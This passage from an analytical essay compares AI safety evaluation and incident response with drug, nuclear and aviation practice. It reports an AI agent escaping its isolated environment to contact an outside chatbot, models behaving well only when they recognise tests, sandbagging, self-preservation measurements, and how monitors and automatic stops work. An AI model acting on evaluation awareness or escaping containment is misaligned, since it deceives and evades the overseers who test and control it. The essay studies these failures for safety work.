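With 100 patterns and a 10% limit on the share of false discoveries, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 1,000, but ten discoveries need only 100 each. The rule reduced the false share to about 10% in these experiments, but it also lost 36% of the true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. Madras and colleagues recovered some of them with a method that counts only the patterns tested. Their guarantee assumes that earlier questions do not affect later answers, which is reasonable for a fixed model without memory but not for an agent that keeps notes.

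Repeated testing can also give AI developers a false pass. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing, and a developer makes ten slightly different versions without fixing the problem. If the results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. A rule that limits only false alarms would not reduce this risk. Zhou and colleagues keep a separate score for deciding when a model has passed, but a pass shows that the model is sound only if the auditor would have found any serious weakness.

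### Safety margins without a known limit

Engineers set a reactor to shut down automatically at a point below the dangerous level by at least the measurement error. AI developers can estimate some of the errors in an alignment test, but they do not know what level is dangerous.

Suppose a developer decides that a model must not exceed its instructions in more than 8% of runs, and tests it 400 times. Sampling error near that limit is about 2.7 percentage points either way. Rewording the test might add another 2.3 points, which is how much one of OpenAI's results moved after a slight revision. If the two errors are independent, they combine to 3.5 points under the engineers' square-root rule, so the developer would set the trigger that far below the limit, at 4.5%.

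Evaluation awareness can bias the measured rate, and engineers include the full size of a bias in their error margin. If the model misbehaves half as often in tests as in real use, a true rate of 8% would look like 4%. Subtracting those 4 points as well would leave a trigger of 0.5%, which an acceptable model might often exceed. The developer also has no sound way to estimate the bias, because that requires knowing how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

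The 8% limit is even harder to justify, because nobody has established what rate of misbehaviour in a simulated office leads to serious harm outside it. Researchers have made more progress on setting thresholds for dangerous abilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a minimum threshold for hacking and another for automated AI research, but its hacking figures remain considerably uncertain, and its estimates for biological weapons still lack key information from experts.

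Some measurement practices are useful even without an exact limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends cautious thresholds because estimates of risk and ability are uncertain. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing for abilities at the critical level and somewhat below it, and agreeing on thresholds before the evaluation begins. Developers could do both for misalignment, provided they present the limit as a judgement rather than a measurement.

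They could also compare each model with the one before it, much as the NRC based its first scram threshold on the record of other plants. But if each version is allowed to be 3.5 percentage points worse than the last, five releases could raise the rate from 5% to 22.5%. Comparing every version with the same fixed model would keep these increases from adding up, though it would not show that the fixed model was safe.

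### When two tests agree

Agreement between tests is strong evidence only if the tests tend to make different mistakes. In an invented example, one model in ten is misaligned, and each of two tests flags 80% of misaligned models and 10% of aligned ones. Among 1,000 models, one test alone would raise 80 correct flags and 90 false ones, so a flagged model would have a 47% chance of being misaligned.

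If the errors are independent, both tests flag 64 of the 100 misaligned models and 9 of the 900 aligned ones. A model flagged by both tests then has an 88% chance of being misaligned.

Now suppose the tests share half of their errors. Ten of the misaligned models recognise both tests and behave well throughout. Both tests also flag 45 aligned models, because both use a grader that misreads those models' refusals. The remaining errors are independent, and each test on its own is as accurate as before.

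| Result | Chance of misalignment if errors are independent | If half are shared | If all are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests flag the model | 88% | 60% | 47% |
| Only one flags it | 16% | 17% | Never happens |
| Neither flags it | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.4% |

With half the errors shared, the second flag raises the chance of misalignment only from 47% to 60%. After two passes, the chance that the model is misaligned is nearly three times as high as it would be with independent errors. A developer who assumed independence could take an expensive step that the evidence does not justify, or release a model with too much confidence.

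Running both tests on the same controls could reveal shared errors, which checking each test separately would not. Among 200 aligned models, tests with independent errors would both flag about two, while tests that share half their errors would both flag about ten. Shared misses are harder to measure because doing so requires misaligned models that recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a step in that direction, a model trained to react to signs of a test without mentioning them. It produces a marker more often when its instructions suggest an evaluation, and almost never when they rule one out.

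AI graders clearly do share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI models judge about 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, so their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) analyses why adding judges does not solve the problem. As the number of judges grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

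Safeguards may have the same weakness. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) reviewed seven alignment approaches and tentatively concluded that many of them can fail in the same ways.

Combining different kinds of evidence should help more than adding another test of the same kind, because an internal detector may pick up something that a model's behaviour does not show. But in the sandbagging experiment, distracting habits made harmless models look suspicious in transcripts and score as suspicious on internal detectors, so the same habit can cause false alarms in both methods.

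Two indicators with a low correlation are useful checks on each other only if both track the danger. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared internal signs of evaluation awareness with what six models wrote, and the correlation never exceeded 0.19. Every prompt came from a test, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no written sign of awareness, so the written sign is a poor second check on the internal one.

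### Models that react to being tested

An AI model might change its behaviour to avoid detection, which a drug does not do. People in the older fields do react to measurement, as when news stories prompt side-effect reports or an operator hesitates to shut down a reactor. But if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more testing will give a more precise estimate of its behaviour under test, not in normal use, and several tests may all be wrong in the same way.

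*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises this objection. If a model can respond to any difference between tests and real use, its behaviour in a limited set of tests cannot prove that it is aligned. The argument applies whether the model is hiding something or merely responding to quirks of test prompts.

A model's reaction to being studied can also cause false alarms. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models sometimes misbehave to give researchers the interesting result they seem to want. Models told they were serving real users still classified 15% to 55% of conversations as tests, and did so more often when the prompt was written in an academic style. The experiments show that this explanation is possible, but they don't show how often it is correct. Baek and colleagues also acknowledge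 that a scheming model might misbehave despite suspecting a test, if it did not trust the clues suggesting one.

A model may behave well only when it recognises a test, but researchers can measure how well it can tell tests from real use. Souly and colleagues used records of their institute's real use of a coding agent to recreate the same tasks in simulation, then asked models which version was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. A model that can't tell the two apart can't reliably behave well only in tests. Souly and colleagues add that if the task itself arouses suspicion, it should do so in real use too, so the test may still be a fair guide.

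Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness by altering its internal activity. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with two models, and neither showed more self-preservation afterwards, which is some evidence that they had not been hiding it. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had a low self-preservation score, but it showed signs of awareness in 42.6% of cases. Without the same experiment on that model, the researchers could not tell whether its low score was genuine.

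Suppression can appear to work because it reduces the total number of remarks a model makes about testing, even if it leaves the safety-related ones, which matter here, untouched. In Zhuang and Aranguri's *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), one model complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described the situation as a test of its abilities than when it described it as a test of safety.

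Measuring how a model reacts to being tested at least helps evaluators decide when to withhold a verdict. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Test awareness is a fairly weak objection to evaluations of ordinary coding work, where real and simulated tasks look much alike. It is a much stronger objection to sabotage tests, which every model that Souly and colleagues tried could distinguish from real work more easily. Developers also have few records of real high-stakes opportunities for sabotage that they could use to make these tests more realistic.

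## Which response practices carry over to AI

On 20 September 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was training on a search task found a flaw in its isolated environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work 2.5 hours after that. Most of the delay came after the person started checking, so a better detector would have saved little time. The timeline comes from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

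### Matching the response to the evidence

Drug regulators reserve their strongest measures for cases with the strongest evidence, and AI developers have even more intermediate steps. Developers can limit who uses a model, which tools it can use or how long it works unattended, and they can lift these limits if the suspicion of misalignment proves wrong.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the paused work case by case, resuming some runs under tighter controls and holding others until changes were made. Safety research moved to the new environments first. After the September escape, OpenAI again halted work broadly, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

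A mild response is useful only if it provides protection or information. Cutting off internet access provides protection whether or not the model is misaligned. Extra testing is less dependable, because a misaligned model that recognises tests may pass the extra ones too.

Graded responses also depend on the developer being able to take stronger action later. The developer can do this while a model runs only on its own servers, but not after publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone may have kept a copy. Publishing the weights therefore calls for stronger evidence of safety than an ordinary release.

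Mild responses can also delay stronger ones. Rofecoxib stayed on sale for more than two years after the FDA added the heart findings to its product information. A developer can reduce this risk by giving each mild measure an end date and stating in advance what evidence would lead to the next step.

### Deadlines for reviewing a flag

EU regulators have 30 days to decide whether to confirm a drug signal, while OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to dismiss a top-priority alert. A medicine normally stays on sale during a review, but an AI training run stops if the reviewers are unsure. OpenAI can use this more cautious default because it can restart a run, whereas patients may have no good substitute for a medicine.

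Investigators may be able to establish within half an hour whether a program contacted an outside server, but they can rarely find out why that quickly. A short deadline therefore suits questions about what a model did, while questions about its aims need a separate, longer one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how staff sort possible incidents by severity, investigate their causes and decide whether to report them. Its section on incidents mentions legal deadlines for reporting to the authorities but sets none for the internal steps.

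A deadline also has to be enforced. If the September alert had top priority, the pause came about two hours later than the 30-minute rule required. Publishing the share of reviews that finish on time would show whether such delays are common.

### Who estimates the risk and who pays for acting

Europe's drug safety committee relies on companies for much of its evidence, but it loses no revenue when a medicine comes off the market. At OpenAI, the advisers who assess risk and the leaders who decide how to respond are part of the company that would lose revenue from a delay. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups.

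Outside assessors could provide some of the missing independence. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, and in November the company signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models are undermining their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research group Transluce, describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR, a non-profit evaluator, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

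A good reason to put assessors inside the company is that they can test models during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

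Critics say the access falls far short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the scheme does not meet the promise. Even with full access, the assessors would only advise OpenAI, which would still decide whether to stop.

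### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Shortly before these agreements, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers because an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not disclosed the specific violations.

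*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the researchers' differing account. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three deny leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press and say the firings have made colleagues afraid to speak.

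The public evidence is not enough to establish why OpenAI fired them. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work, and a dismissal for a real breach can still frighten colleagues. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR, but the November agreements show that the work continued. It is harder to check whether the firings made employees afraid to speak, because a concern that nobody raises leaves no record, just as a reactor operator's hesitation leaves none when no scram follows.

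OpenAI's later arrangement with Apollo sets clearer rules for talking to outsiders. Apollo's assessors can speak with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This protects employees from accidental breaches, but it also means OpenAI learns who approached the assessors. Someone with an unwelcome concern would be safer with an independent contact who could hear it in confidence.

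### Counting false alarms without punishing people

AI research teams have a reason to hesitate before pausing, because a pause delays their work, just as reactor operators have a reason to hesitate when manual scrams count against their plant. When a top-priority alert arrives, OpenAI pages its research teams along with its safety and security teams, so some of the people deciding whether the alert is false are people whose work a pause would delay.

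Although software raises many of these alerts, fear of punishment can still affect the people who set the thresholds and decide which alerts to dismiss. A target for fewer false alarms would encourage them to set the thresholds too high.

Counting false alarms also requires finding out which alerts were false. Server logs may show whether a model broke into a system, but investigators may never be able to confirm or rule out suspected deception. If a developer confirmed 10 of 100 alerts, refuted 60 and could not resolve 30, between 60% and 90% were false. Reporting the unresolved alerts separately would remove the temptation to count them as harmless.

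Developers should also recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts. If 100 rechecks found no real problem, then probably fewer than 3% of all dismissed alerts were real problems. This would measure mistakes in the review, but not misbehaviour that the monitors never flagged.

OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure, and its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. The group consists of OpenAI leaders, so an employee who disagrees with management has to appeal to other managers. Pilots in the United States have more protection because, since 1976, they have been able to send safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names before sharing the lessons.

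### Publishing findings before they are certain

The L'Aquila commission wanted officials to publish earthquake forecasts continuously, but AI developers publish much of their safety evidence when they release a model or after an incident. A month without news could therefore mean that nothing happened or that an investigation is unfinished. A regular report of how much activity the developer monitored, how many alerts it received and how many remain unresolved would let readers tell which.

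OpenAI says it investigates failed safeguards even when they cause no harm, and discloses them where possible and "appropriate", which leaves it a lot of discretion. Its agreement with Apollo limits that discretion over Apollo's findings. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers will not assume that missing evidence means Apollo found no problem.

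Publishing a detailed report on an AI test can create new risks, whereas publishing an earthquake forecast cannot change the earthquake. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, which may include descriptions of earlier tests, so the report could help a later model recognise a test. It could also help an attacker exploit a weakness. Developers can reduce these risks by publishing results promptly but giving sensitive details only to outside assessors. They also need to tell users what to do about a finding, such as requiring approval before an agent deletes files. The British pill warning caused harm even though the official advice was sensible, so the wording and delivery of such advice matter too.

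### Safety cases and incident reports

Some proposals for AI borrow openly from older industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer and makes the developer's assumptions easier to challenge.

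OpenAI admits that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Older industries have had trouble with safety cases too. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the dangers it should have revealed. An AI company that writes a safety case after deciding to release a model could make the same mistake.

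Incident reporting is more developed. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. As passed in 2025, the law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The developer makes the first judgement about whether the behaviour shows such a risk.

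Public incident databases can mix the actions of AI systems with other kinds of events. The OECD's monitor, for example, lists the closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which was a reorganisation, as an incident or hazard.

Monitoring products after release carries over more easily in principle, because developers can record what their models do in far more detail than doctors record the effects of drugs. But AI developers keep most of their records private, whereas EU drug regulators can search the side-effect database themselves. An outside body would need at least a sample of a developer's records to detect a problem the developer had missed or dismissed.

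### Where a stop should be automatic

Reactors shut down automatically because an accident can develop within seconds, a needless shutdown is tolerable, and instruments can measure how close the danger is. Some AI incidents meet similar conditions. Software can check whether a model has reached the internet, and an agent can do a lot of damage while people discuss what to do. OpenAI now stops isolated research automatically when its monitors detect an internet connection.

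OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out these stops, which blocks a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitors either raise an alert or pause a task directly, depending on the risk. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests to run the models it covers, much as a reactor's control rods drop when the power fails.

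The comparison with reactor shutdowns is weaker outside the laboratory. Inserting the control rods makes a reactor safer, but stopping an AI agent halfway through a customer's task could leave a database corrupted or a payment incomplete. An automatic stop for such work needs a safe stopping point or a person ready to take over.

Cancelling a model or abandoning a major training run, by contrast, is expensive, the evidence is harder to interpret, and there is usually time to investigate. Those are good reasons to rely on judgement, but commercial pressure is also strongest in these decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports the company's argument that a developer holding back alone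 can fall behind. OpenAI proposes that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before exceeding agreed limits, but it has not yet specified the exact threshold or how to pass the check.

Until developers agree on such limits, an automatic delay is a reasonable compromise for large decisions. A bad test result would postpone the release until reviewers had published their reasons for going ahead, so the company could still overrule a false alarm but could not dismiss any alarm in secret.

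### A three-level trigger

An invented example shows when such a trigger is worth having. Suppose a developer considers 1,000 releases, and 20 of the models are dangerously misaligned. Each dangerous model would cause $500 million of harm if released without precautions. The developer has three possible responses:

| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Two more weeks of testing | $2 million | 30% |
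| Limited release | $20 million | 70% |
| Cancellation | $100 million | 100% |

The tests sort the models into four groups, and the trigger assigns a response to each:

| Test result | Dangerous models | Sound models | Chance of danger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 5 | 835 | 0.6% | Full release |
| Level 1 | 5 | 115 | 4.2% | More testing |
| Level 2 | 5 | 27 | 15.6% | Limited release |
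| Level 3 | 5 | 3 | 62.5% | Cancellation |

The best response is the one with the lowest total of its own cost and the harm it fails to prevent:

expected cost = cost of response + chance of danger × share of harm not prevented × total harm

At level 2, a limited release costs 20 + 0.156 × 0.3 × 500, or about $43 million. More testing would cost about $57 million, a full release $78 million and cancellation $100 million.

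If the developer never acted on the tests, the 1,000 releases would cause $10 billion of harm. With the trigger, precautions would cost $1.68 billion and prevent $5 billion of harm, for a net saving of $3.32 billion. A cruder trigger that cancelled every flagged model would cost $16 billion and prevent only $7.5 billion of harm, so it would be worse than never acting.

A developer without a trigger may still act on its own judgement, and good judgement can work better than the trigger. Suppose its leaders correctly dismiss half of the false alarms at each level, saving $535 million in needless precautions. Wrongly dismissing a tenth of the flagged dangerous models would cost $439 million, after subtracting the cost of the precautions not taken. The leaders would therefore do better than the trigger only if they dismissed fewer than about one in eight of those models. Even if they recognised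 every false alarm, they would do worse than the trigger if they dismissed more than a quarter of the flagged dangerous models.

The best response to each result depends on the inputs:

| Change to the example | No flag | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Release | Test | Limit | Cancel |
| Only 0.2% of models are dangerous | Release | Release | Test | Limit |
| The harm is $5 billion | Test | Limit | Cancel | Cancel |
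| Cancellation costs $500 million | Release | Test | Limit | Limit |
| The developer counts only $50 million of the harm | Release | Release | Test | Test |

The last row represents a company that bears a tenth of the harm and ignores the rest. It would never cancel or limit a release, although its estimate of the danger is the same as before. An outside assessor who corrected its probabilities would not change that. Someone would have to make the company count the harm to others, through legal liability or a rule it could not waive.

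The choice at level 3 is also close. Cancellation stops being the best response once it costs more than about $114 million, so a company with no other model to sell could reasonably prefer a limited release. This assumes the limited release prevents 70% of the harm, which would be hard to verify for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

With the other numbers unchanged, the original trigger is better than never acting if more than about 0.5% of models are dangerous. It would still be better than never acting if it flagged only one in five dangerous models instead of three in four, provided the flags were spread evenly across the three levels.
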